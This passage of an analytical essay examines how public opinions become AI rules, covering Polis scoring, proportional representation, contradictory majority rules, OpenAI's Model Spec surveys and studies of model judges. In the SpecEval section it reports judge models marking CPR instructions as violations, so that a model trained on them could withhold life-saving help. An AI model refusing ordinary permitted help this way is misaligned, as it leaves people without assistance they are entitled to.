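But the score gives a minority only something like a veto, which doesn't help it get its own statements through. For example, the 200 people might want the AI to cope with users who switch languages mid-sentence. In the small group, 95 per cent might agree. In the large group, 40 per cent might agree, 5 per cent disagree and 55 per cent pass because they never switch languages this way. The score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, far below Anthropic's cut-off, although hardly anyone objects.

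A pass lowers the agreement rate as much as a disagreement does. If Polis left passes out of the calculation, the large group's rate would be 40/45, or 89 per cent, and the statement would score 0.84. But a statement that most people did not understand could then qualify on the votes of the few who did.

Passes had already lowered this statement's priority in the routing, so it would also have collected fewer votes. Two steps would therefore penalise the same kind of statement for the same reason, and no one appears to have measured their combined effect.

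Polis also has a separate way to find what matters to one group. For each statement, it divides the estimated agreement rate inside a group by the rate outside it. Polis uses this ratio in its reports to list the statements most typical of each group. In the example, the ratio for the small group would be 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A chain that takes only the consensus scores from Polis discards this information.

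Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, question the assumption behind scores of this type, that a statement is representative if people who otherwise differ both endorse it. They call this the bridging hypothesis. They imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, with everyone agreeing with the rest of their own party. One person from each party also shares an opinion that nobody else holds. If each statement's score is its lowest agreement rate in any group, that opinion scores 1 per cent. It beats statements that all 100 members of one party support, which score zero because nobody in the other party agrees.

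Polis's own formula would avoid the problem in this example. With its adjustment for small samples, a statement that one whole party supports would score about 0.01 and the shared opinion about 0.0004, both far below a reasonable cut-off. But bridging scores in general can still rank a statement highly when few people care about it, because they measure how evenly support is spread.

### Giving each group a claim to a place

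Another approach, from social choice theory, treats the selected statements as a committee that should represent everyone. Halpern and colleagues start from the case where 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another. If organisers keep the statements with the most votes, every selected statement comes from the first set.

A condition called *justified representation* rules this out. Suppose n people vote and organisers select k statements. Any group of at least n/k people who all agree with some statement must contain at least one person who agrees with something on the final list. With Anthropic's numbers, 1,002 people and 75 principles, this would apply to any 14 people who agreed with the same statement. Nobody has to identify opinion groups first, so organisers don't have to choose between two groups and three.

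One method that meets the condition gives less credit for each additional selected statement that a person agrees with. The first counts 1, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on, and the method chooses the list with the highest total. Suppose organisers have two places to fill and the camps have 51 and 49 people. Two statements from the larger camp would score 51 × 1.5 = 76.5, while one from each camp would score 51 + 49 = 100.

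Justified representation is a weak guarantee, however. If everybody agrees with "The AI should be honest" and it is on the list, everybody counts as represented, and Dana's group of 14 has no claim to another statement. In Halpern and colleagues' tests, several statements had nearly universal approval, which made the conditions trivial to satisfy, so they removed every statement that more than 60 per cent of participants approved. The same step would remove most of what Anthropic's participants agreed on. A stricter version, *balanced* justified representation, assigns each person to one selected statement and requires roughly equal numbers for each, so one popular statement can't represent everyone.

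### What missing votes allow

Counting the votes for each statement separately does not guarantee fair representation. For example, three statements might each have 50 per cent support when the list has room for only two. Half the participants support only the first statement, and the other half support both the second and the third. Choosing the second and third would leave half the participants without any statement they support. The organisers can discover this overlap only if some people have voted on more than one of the three statements.

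When each person votes on only a small share of the statements, few people vote on the same ones. If 1,000 people each voted on 34 statements chosen at random from 275, about 124 would vote on any given statement, about 15 on both statements in any given pair, and fewer than 2 on all three in any given set of three.

When organisers decide in advance which statements each person will see, Halpern and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, the number of voters needed for a reliable guarantee grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements multiplies the voters needed by about 2,000.

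Using earlier votes to choose which statements people see next helps a great deal. One adaptive algorithm shows each new participant the current shortlist and a few other statements, then swaps statements when the votes suggest that doing so would improve representation. The number of voters it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. But its guarantee of representation requires each person to vote on more statements than the shortlist contains. Anthropic could not have met that requirement with 34 votes per person and 75 principles.

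Halpern and colleagues simulated different methods of choosing 5, 7 or 10 statements from 13 sets of Polis votes, using software to predict the missing votes. Keeping the most popular statements reached their representation threshold in 62 per cent of cases, even with access to every vote. An improved version of the adaptive algorithm reached it in 83 per cent of cases, using only 20 votes per person. Missing the threshold doesn't prove that a list is unfair, because the threshold is stricter than the condition it stands for. The test also didn't include group-aware consensus.

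### Comparing the methods

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, tested a bridging score on comments about campus protests from the discussion platform Remesh. The score was a comment's lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The researchers used it to select eight comments for each of ten questions. On average, 15 per cent of people approved of none of the eight. When the researchers also required justified representation, this share fell to 4 per cent.

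Without the requirement, the selected comments' total bridging score was only 6 per cent higher on average. In theory it could have been eight times as high, but here one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the requirement. On this evidence, organisers can keep most of the common ground and still represent people it leaves out.

Each participant rated only a few comments and Remesh predicted their other votes, so the figures for the share of unrepresented people depend on those predictions. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent for such predictions, so the true shares could be noticeably different.

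The choice of groups mattered too. A classifier that scored only the wording of comments, for qualities such as respect and reasoning, left 4 per cent of people unrepresented without any added requirement. Revel and colleagues suggest that bridging between three political groups may miss other differences. The predictions might also favour longer comments, which the classifier scored highly.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared more methods on six of the Remesh questions, and none was best on every measure. On the two most divisive questions, methods with a representation requirement did best when the list had only two or three statements. Bridging did better than simple popularity but usually left more people unrepresented than methods with that requirement. With somewhat longer lists, a method that just chose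 statements with different voting patterns sometimes beat justified representation. The results were similar in data from a UK citizens' assembly where every vote was known, so prediction errors probably don't explain the pattern.

On the four less divisive questions, the choice of method mattered much less. Five statements picked at random left under 5 per cent of people with nothing they approved of. A constitution with 75 principles about widely shared values would easily pass the same test, whichever method selected the principles. Checking whether such a list included the statements people cared about most would be more useful, but agree-or-disagree votes don't record how much someone cares.

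All these comparisons reused old votes. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) instead reports a randomised trial in which a nationally representative US sample judged how well different summaries of a discussion represented their concerns. A summary from a method based on social choice theory consistently did better than the Polis summary. The trial compared whole summaries, so it can't show whether the grouping, the scoring or the choice of statements made the difference. Venkat also thought the winning method needed more theoretical work before organisers could rely on it in practice.

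## What changes when opinions become rules and a model applies them?

A list of statements can represent every group fairly and still be impossible to follow, because participants vote on statements one at a time, but a model may have to apply several in a single answer.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Dana and two other invented participants, Ben and Chloe, vote on three rules for an AI that answers medical questions.

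| | Answer every medical question | Label every guess | Never give a medical answer labelled as a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each person's views are consistent. Dana wants an answer every time, with a label if it is a guess. Ben likes labels on other topics but thinks patients ignore them, so he would rather the AI declined to guess about medicine. Chloe thinks labels frighten patients and refusals leave them without help, so she wants answers without labels.

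Each rule wins by two votes to one, but the rules conflict when a patient asks a medical question that the AI can only guess at. The AI has to answer and label the answer as a guess, yet it must never give a medical answer with that label.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. They proved that it extends beyond majority voting. No voting method that accepts every combination of consistent individual views, treats all voters alike, and decides each proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone can always produce a collective view that is consistent, takes a side on every question, and includes whatever follows from it.

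Selecting rules one by one can lead to the dilemma because the procedure doesn't check whether the selected rules are compatible. On Polis, for example, a statement's score doesn't fall when it contradicts another one near the top of the list.

A high cut-off gives some protection against contradictory rules. If *k* rules cannot all hold together, a consistent voter accepts at most *k* − 1 of them. With two opinion groups, at least one of the rules must then have a group-aware consensus score of ((*k* − 1)/*k*)² or less, which is 0.69 for six rules and 0.73 for seven. A strict contradiction could therefore pass Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723 only if it took at least seven rules to produce. This assumes that everyone votes consistently on every rule, but real participants see only a fraction of the list and may approve two conflicting statements several minutes apart without noticing.

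The protection also leaves the list without a rule on the disputed question, so the model has to settle it some other way. Reserving places on the list for groups who disagree would fill that gap but let conflicting rules back in. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes choosing a constitution as an election with several winners, and criticises Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees. Even a guarantee of fair representation would not ensure that the rules are consistent with each other.

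List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid inconsistent results. Discussion might help if it led people to line up along one spectrum, with the supporters of each rule all on one side of its opponents. Majority voting by an odd number of people is then always consistent. Another option is to vote on some rules first and let those results settle the rest, but this lets whoever sets the order choose the outcome. If Dana's group starts with answering and labelling, both pass and the group has to drop the ban on labelled medical answers. If it starts with labelling and the ban, the AI will have to leave some questions unanswered.

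The group can also hand the decision to an authority. When companies consult the public, they are usually that authority, because their own staff decide what goes into the final document.

### How OpenAI looked for gaps in its rules

In a 2025 survey, OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people to rank four answers to each prompt, so it had to infer rules from the rankings. It chose prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them.

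Public opinion had already had some influence on the Model Spec they were indirectly judging. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes earlier pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and the early results led to some changes.

OpenAI compared people's rankings with the Spec by giving a reasoning model the Spec and the same four answers, and telling it to rank them as the Spec required. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

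OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and proposed changes. The ranker then re-ranked the answers using the changed text, and the system kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or did not address each change.

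The ranker's reading of the Spec therefore affects the automated route twice, once in identifying a gap and again in testing the remedy. OpenAI's example of a rule open to many interpretations is that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Suppose the drafters meant that the model should write a one-sided essay on request and add a note about the evidence, but the ranker interprets the rule as forbidding the note. If participants prefer essays with the note, the ranker will report a gap. A proposal to require the note will then close the gap, and the test will look like a success even though only the ranker's interpretation was wrong.

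This mistake would do little harm, because the company's reviewers know what the rule meant and can treat the change as a clarification. The opposite mistake, in which the ranker misses a real disagreement between the Spec and the public, is more serious because the reviewers may never learn that they should have changed something.

The ranker's training gives a reason to expect such mistakes. OpenAI notes that it included data about human preferences, which probably influences how the ranker interprets the rules. A ranker that favours answers people like would agree with the public whatever the Spec required, so the 80 per cent figure reflects the model's learned preferences as well as the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement depends on the document.

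Chance can also make a proposal look useful. If 20 worthless proposals each changed the measured agreement at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would appear to improve it by about 1.9 points. Repeating the rankings would reveal a lucky proposal, but only a different ranker or a person could catch one that relied on a misreading. OpenAI acknowledges that the automated results can change with the underlying model.

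The human-led route has a more independent test, because participants' reasons contain information that the ranker's output does not. But the ranker still helped decide which gaps the researcher looked at, and a general rule is hard to infer from what people wrote about one conversation. OpenAI accepts that it could settle whether the inference was right only by asking people about the proposed changes and their effects on the model, which it did not do.

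Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Survey participants had judged each behaviour separately, so the reviewers had to weigh conflicts that the survey left out. For example, a participant could favour allowing erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. Ranking answers avoids a vote on each rule, but like the votes of Dana, Ben and Chloe, it doesn't settle what should happen when two reasonable wishes conflict.

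### Cutting fifteen criteria to four

The same survey produced a rare measurement of a single distillation step. Participants ranked the answers and rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt on a scale from −10 to 10, and they could add their own criteria. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these responses into two checklists for each prompt. The full version has 15.4 criteria on average, some of which conflict. For the short version, language models and human reviewers merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict.

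One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full checklist included a request to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another to include relevant Islamic context. The short checklist left out both but included a request for simple analogies.

Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people, about 70 per cent of them from the original survey, to rank three answers to each of a selection of 140 prompts. The full checklist put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd 75 per cent of the time. The short one, about a quarter as long, did so 76 per cent of the time, so by this measure shortening the list did not reduce agreement with the crowd. The two checklists agreed on about 90 per cent of pairs. These figures imply that each matched the crowd on about half of the remaining 10 per cent.

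Yet Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often "reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. The two findings are compatible because the test used the crowd's average ranking as its standard. If 80 out of 100 people want an answer that gives both sides and 20 want a clear verdict, the balanced answer will come first in the average ranking. A checklist that doesn't mention a verdict would predict that ranking perfectly, even though it leaves out what the 20 people asked for.

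The choice of answers made the loss even harder to detect. All three were versions of the answer the crowd had liked best in the original survey: the unchanged answer, a rewrite that added criteria from the full checklist, and a rewrite for general clarity and helpfulness. An answer that appealed mainly to a minority was unlikely to be included.

The researchers had designed the four original answers to reflect different viewpoints. The full checklist matched the crowd's order of these answers only 61 per cent of the time, and the short one 58 per cent. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly, partly because the original answers had a wider range of checklist scores. But they also found that larger differences in score make preferences easier to predict, so the wider range should have raised the original figures. A more likely explanation for the lower figures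 is that the later test was easier. One of its answers had been rewritten to meet more criteria, and people may have preferred it for the same improvements that raised its score.

Both checklists also predicted individuals' preferences less accurately than the crowd's, picking the answer a given person preferred only a little over 60 per cent of the time. A more direct test of what the short checklist lost would measure how well each version predicts the choices of people who disagreed with the average ranking. The data are public, so other researchers could run this test.

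The shortening process may not always favour the majority. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, so a criterion that one person rated 10 could outrank one that sixteen people rated 8 on average, unless the merging corrected for this.

### One rule, several readings

After the earlier steps, a model usually still has to interpret the rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether 16 other models followed rules that developers had published. Under one OpenAI rule, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. If a developer used such judges in training, a model could learn to withhold life-saving instructions because of a rule meant to prevent harm.

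Ahmed and colleagues also tested each developer's models against that developer's own rules, using the developer's own models as judges. Anthropic's models passed 82 per cent of the tests, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The researchers deliberately included prompts that were likely to cause violations, so these figures don't show how often the models break the rules in everyday use. Google's figure is the least informative because the rules used for it came from Sparrow, a 2022 research project.

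Conflicts between rules also cause disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent on IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four developers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

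The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Where the five differed most, all of them broke or possibly broke the Spec in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they differed little. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of problems in the document, though difficult requests could produce both disagreement and violations even under a well-written Spec. When the researchers read individual cases, they also found rules that directly conflicted. For instance, refusing a risky but possibly legitimate research request broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it broke a safety rule.

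The three models used as judges also disagreed, although each received the full Spec and the same 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of the answers as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36 per cent each. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers, compared with a little over half expected by chance. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained no false statements, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate.

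OpenAI's ranker is also a model interpreting written rules. People disagreed with it about 20 per cent of the time, while the judges in this experiment disagreed with one another 23 to 32 per cent of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because the judges were older models giving verdicts on unusually hard cases, whereas the ranker ranked answers. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between the public and the Spec may be disagreement with one model's interpretation of it.

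*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with the interpretation of laws. Ambiguity can arise when someone writes a rule and again when someone applies it, and both kinds end up in the training data. The paper criticises principles from Anthropic's public constitution such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, which gives the model judging responses almost no guidance. A judge in court can consult the record of how lawmakers arrived at a law, but the model receives a principle without its history. Participants' explanations could serve as that record if organisers kept them with the rules.

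They tested two remedies, rewriting ambiguous rules and instructing the judges in how to interpret them, on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Both made a panel of judge models significantly more consistent. But consistent judges can all be wrong about what the public meant. If someone clarified Dana's rule by requiring a percentage beside every guess, every judge might agree on which answers complied, even though she had asked only for a label.

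Developers can also say which rule takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI gives each instruction in the Spec a level of authority, and tries to name likely conflicts and settle them with examples. Where honesty conflicts with warmth, for instance, the model should be polite but not tell white lies. This resembles List and Pettit's method of deciding some questions before others. Setting priorities makes a model's behaviour more predictable, but OpenAI chose the order itself and did not ask its survey participants to choose one.

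### What training does with conflicting rules

When principles conflict and have no order of priority, the training method determines which one prevails. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that vague or conflicting principles leave annotators and training algorithms substantial discretion.

Constitutional AI, for example, uses one principle at a time to compare two answers. Suppose a developer trains a model on the three medical rules, and the possible answers are a labelled guess, an unlabelled guess and a refusal. The rule about labels favours the labelled guess over the unlabelled one, the ban on labelled medical answers favours the reverse, and the rule about answering every question is neutral. The other two comparisons also have one rule on each side and one neutral. Over many random draws the rules cancel out, so the outcome depends on the tendencies of the model and the AI judge.

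Repeating the rule about labels would break the tie. If the list contained two versions of it, the unlabelled guess would lose both of its comparisons by two to one. An editor who merged the two versions to tidy the list would therefore change how the model behaves, even though the list would still mean the same thing.

Training on human choices can add a loss of its own. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a single score that predicts their choices. The developer then trains the AI to produce high-scoring answers. If people compare every pair equally often, the standard form of reward model ranks answers by their total number of wins. In this invented example, 100 people compare the three answers to a medical question:

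| Answer | Ranking by 55 people | Ranking by 45 people | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled guess | 1st | 3rd | 110 |
| Unlabelled guess | 2nd | 1st | 145 |
| Refusal | 3rd | 2nd | 45 |

The unlabelled guess gets the highest score, although 55 per cent of people prefer the labelled one to either alternative. Without a refusal among the options, the labelled guess would have won 55 to 45. A developer can therefore change the result by adding an answer that hardly anyone wants.

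Whether this is a distortion depends on the aim. The unlabelled guess is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it is the wrong answer if the aim was to report what most people prefer. The crowd ranking in CoVal can also put a compromise above the answer most people prefer, because Hitzig and colleagues averaged the positions that people gave each answer.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that proves when alignment methods violate conditions that a fair method of combining preferences should meet. These proofs show that a loss can occur but don't measure its size in practice, which would depend on how much people disagree. If everyone ranked the three answers in the same order, pooling their choices would lose nothing.

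A single score also leads to a single kind of answer. The 45 people in the example get the answer they want, but if the labelled guess had won by 55 to 45, a model trained to maximise its score would have gained nothing by giving an unlabelled guess 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI has raised the possibility of offering several defaults that reflect different values. This would avoid forcing one compromise on everyone, though someone would still have to decide which defaults to offer.

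### Recording where a value applies

Some conflicts disappear when people explain which situations they have in mind. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used this idea to design a process called *moral graph elicitation*. They tested it with 500 Americans, chosen to match the country on age, sex and political affiliation, using three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

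A GPT-4 chatbot first interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when making a similar choice in their own life. It turned the replies into a "values card", which the participant could edit. "Honesty" might become several cards, such as one about matching a statement to the strength of the evidence and another about noticing how one's words could mislead. Dana's request would fit the first card much better than a general principle that the AI should be honest.

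Participants then compared pairs of values in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They read a short story by GPT-4 about a person who moved from one value to the other, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 links.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the leading values in each context. If people judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, some of the support for B passes to C. This can raise the ranking of a value that few people would suggest. The most common value among participants with experience of considering an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As votes came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple count. This is promising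 for preserving expertise, but it concerns one value on one question.

The graph could resolve some of the conflicts between Dana, Ben and Chloe by separating the situations involved. They might agree on labels for a patient choosing between treatments, and on a direct answer for someone in an emergency. It can't remove every conflict, because majorities decide the links one at a time, and these can form a circle in which A is wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. Software can easily detect a circle, but the same contradiction can go unnoticed in a list of principles. The trial produced one small circle, which the researchers ignored when they ranked the values.

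When participants saw their value's position beside its neighbours, 89 per cent thought it was fair. They also rated the process more highly than other participants rated two Polis exercises that the researchers ran for comparison.

The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so the votes may partly measure how persuasive the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. Showing other participants a story about the reverse change would help to measure it. If majorities approved of both directions, the link would reflect the storytelling.

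It is also unclear how much the contexts affected participants' judgements. Participants judged values from other questions to be wise for their own question 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for values from their own question. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply well to new situations. The result could equally mean that many cards were agreeable enough to suit any situation, although the software had already picked the cards closest to each participant's concerns.

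To use the graph, a model must recognise which context it is in, find the leading value for that context and apply it. It could make a mistake at any of these steps. In one demonstration, GPT-4 followed them in a conversation with a parent whose child refused to take prescribed medication. Klingefjord and colleagues had not finished training a model on a moral graph when they published, so they could not compare its behaviour with that of a model trained on a list of principles.

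## How can the whole chain be tested and made more reliable?

Most evaluations of elicitation chains test only one step, as the trial of the moral graph did. Even if every step passed its own test, the chain could still distort public opinion, because a step can work well and still produce the wrong input for the next one.

Suppose a summariser receives 200 comments asking an AI to label its guesses and three asking it for more jokes, and writes one accurate sentence about each request. A checker would find no invented claims and no missing topics. The next step ranks topics by how often they come up, which is sensible for raw comments. But each topic appears only once in the summary, so labels and jokes get equal priority.

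Mahajan points out that the usual checks on AI-written text examine only the output. A summary can be fluent, easy to explain and free of invented claims and still leave out a minority's views, so the Canadian audit compared summaries with what participants had written.

Later steps often can't repair weak principles drafted at the start. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) describes this problem in software that infers a constitution from people's choices between pairs of answers. The software drafts principles, groups similar ones, picks one at random from each group and filters the result. In test runs, many drafts fitted only the example they came from. The later steps could discard a bad principle but not rewrite it, so weak drafts took the place of better ones.

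### Tests that run from end to end

The most direct test is to recruit new participants in the same way, repeat every step and compare the resulting rules. Different staff should run each repetition, since moderators and drafters also make choices. Coders then check whether each rule has a match in meaning on the other lists, without knowing which run it came from. If only half the rules have a match, much of any one list is due to chance. This test measures variance, but it would miss a bias in recruitment because every run would share it.

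Repeating the whole chain is expensive but feasible. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, ran a chain with at least 1,500 participants in about two weeks for roughly $10,000, so ten runs would cost about $100,000. They ran it three times, but each time on a different topic, so the results don't show how much the rules vary by chance. A cheaper option is to split one group of participants at random and take the two halves through the chain separately.

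To find out how much a single step matters, organisers can save the output of every step, change one step and rerun everything after it. For example, two models could summarise the same transcripts, with grouping, selection and drafting then done the same way for both. Organisers should compare the final rules, because a large difference between summaries may disappear at a later cut-off and a small one may grow. They also need to rerun the chain with nothing changed, because a model can give different answers to the same input. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) presents a platform for group experiments with people and AI. Its modular stages, such as surveys and chats, would suit this kind of swapping.

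Researchers can also plant invented comments and track them through the later steps. They should do this in a copy of the consultation so that the real rules aren't affected. Suppose they add 30 comments making a rare request and 30 expressing a common view, with the same mix of lengths and styles. If coders can still recognise 12 of the rare comments and 20 of the common ones after the summary, and 6 and 15 after drafting, the retention ratio is 0.6 for the summary, 0.67 for drafting and 0.4 for the two together. Planted comments can't test recruitment, and if researchers write more clearly than the public does, the test will underestimate the losses.

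Finally, organisers can show the rules to people from the target population who took no part in the process. They should write down what they want from the AI before they see any rules, so that polished wording doesn't influence their answers. They then say whether each wish is present, altered or missing, and apply the rules to a few hard cases. Some of them should receive a control list of rules that a model wrote without public input. If that list scores just as well, approval of the real rules is not evidence that the chain passed on what the public said.

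### Telling adding from compounding

Researchers have to test both steps in every combination to see whether two errors make each other worse. Suppose 20 per cent of a population distrust AI, and the organisers want 20 per cent of the rules to reflect this group's priorities. The table gives invented averages over many runs.

| | Human summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 20% | 16% |
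| Skewed sample | 14% | 6% |

The skewed sample alone lowers the group's share by 6 points, from 20 to 14 per cent, and the AI summary alone lowers it by 4 points, to 16 per cent. If the errors only added up, the two together would lower the share by 10 points, to 10 per cent. The share actually falls to 6 per cent, and neither error alone explains the extra 4 points. Statisticians call this extra drop an *interaction* and calculate it as (6 − 14) − (16 − 20) = −4.

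Losses can also multiply, so the odds need checking too. With a balanced sample, the AI summary multiplies the group's odds by 0.76. The same ratio would leave the group with 11 per cent in the skewed sample, but the actual ratio there is 0.39. The AI summary therefore reduces the group's odds more when fewer of its members are present, which is compounding in the strict sense. A result of 10 or 11 per cent would not have shown compounding. A result of 13 per cent would have suggested that the errors overlapped, perhaps because poor recruitment had already excluded the people whose comments the AI would have dropped.

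Interactions between factors are hard to detect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment that compared five decision methods among people with sound or mistaken prior beliefs. The researchers based the sample size on the interaction between decision method and prior beliefs because it was "the most demanding effect".

In an elicitation chain, the sample size is the number of runs, because everyone in a run shares the same summary and the same rules. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, an experiment needs about 50 runs of each of the four combinations, or 200 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point interaction. At the prices Konya and colleagues paid, 200 runs would cost about $2 million. Detecting an average effect of the same size would take a quarter as many runs.

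Having people and a model summarise the same transcripts would need far fewer samples, because differences between samples would no longer add noise to the comparison. If the gap between the human and model versions has a standard deviation of 3 points, about ten balanced and ten skewed samples would be enough.

### The closest published experiments

No published experiment appears to have varied several steps of a complete elicitation chain together. The nearest ones cover parts of it.

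In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and divided a budget among four priorities. They randomised six factors at once. Agents had more influence on the outcome when they spoke later, or when their instructions told them to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. The underlying model also mattered, but a more analytical style made no significant difference. The main results give the effect of each factor separately, so they don't show how factors combine, such as whether long messages help late speakers most. The experiment also varied only the discussion step, not the other steps in the chain.

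Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, came closer by varying who votes, which AI model stands in for absent voters, what the ballot looks like and how the votes are counted. They used data from US elections and from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on which projects the city should fund. Each model received a voter's profile and filled in a ballot for that person.

The models were poor at copying individuals. On a measure that compares projects in pairs, their ballots were only 5.7 per cent consistent with people's real ballots in the Aarau vote, compared with 84.5 per cent for the two-way choice in US elections. Yet the models' ballots and the real ones produced much more similar winners, especially under proportional rules. One of these rules, the *method of equal shares*, gives every voter an equal part of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters can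 pay for it from their parts. Outcomes under the proportional rules were 69.9 per cent consistent on average, which was 31.6 per cent higher than under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The figure was still 22.8 per cent higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

The damage done by the faulty ballots therefore depended on the counting rule. An organiser who tested only the ballots would have rejected the models, and testing only the counting rules would not have shown how much the choice of rule mattered.

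Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. Even with 80 per cent of voters absent, 84 per cent of the winners stayed the same. A rule this resilient to wrong ballots may also barely respond when opinions really change. Running the rule on random ballots would show how much of the stability comes from the rule itself.

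The evidence on local projects also comes from one city, and the tests of absent voters used a population of just 252. The models had a lot of information about these voters, including which kinds of project they favoured. Rules for an AI have no prices, so it's unclear whether equal shares would protect a list of principles in the same way.

### A guarantee that allows for the model's mistakes

Another approach is to prove in advance how much damage a model's errors can do. *Generative Social Choice*, which Sara Fish and colleagues first released in 2023, starts by assuming that a language model can do two things perfectly: predict how highly any person would rate any statement, and write the best statement for a group of a given size. If 100 people are to share a list of five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. The process works like this:

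1. The model writes the statement that does best with some group of 20 people, judged by the least enthusiastic person in the group.
2. The process adds this statement to the list and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

The result satisfies balanced justified representation. For example, if 20 people would all rate the same statement 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 6, the process guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 5 or higher.

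To see why, suppose all 20 ended up with statements they rate below 5. When the first of them was set aside, the whole group was still waiting, so the model could have written the statement they all rate at 5. It must have written one at least as good, and everyone set aside with that one rates it 5 or higher. That includes the first person, which contradicts the assumption.

The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those that no participant thought of, but it applies only to groups that are large enough. If only two other people in 100 share Dana's view, their group is too small.

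When the researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion policy, GPT-4o's predictions missed people's actual ratings by 0.93 points on average. To account for such errors, the guarantee in the 2025 successor, also called *Generative Social Choice*, weakens by 2β + δ, where β is the prediction error and δ is the writing error. The prediction error counts twice because the model can underrate a good statement's appeal, so the process passes it over, and can also overrate how much people like the statements they end up with.

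If both errors are at most 1 point, the loss is 3 points. A group whose members would all give some statement a 6 is then guaranteed only that at least one member gets a statement they rate 3 or higher. The guarantee could be weaker still, because β is the largest prediction error, and an average error of 0.93 means that some errors are larger.

Errors in finding supporters multiply instead. Suppose the model's statements attract only 80 per cent of the support that the best ones would, and the model considers only statements up to 80 per cent of the permitted length. A group then needs to be 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.56, times as large to have a claim, which means 32 people instead of 20. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the process did much better on average when the researchers added random errors in simulated populations of 60.

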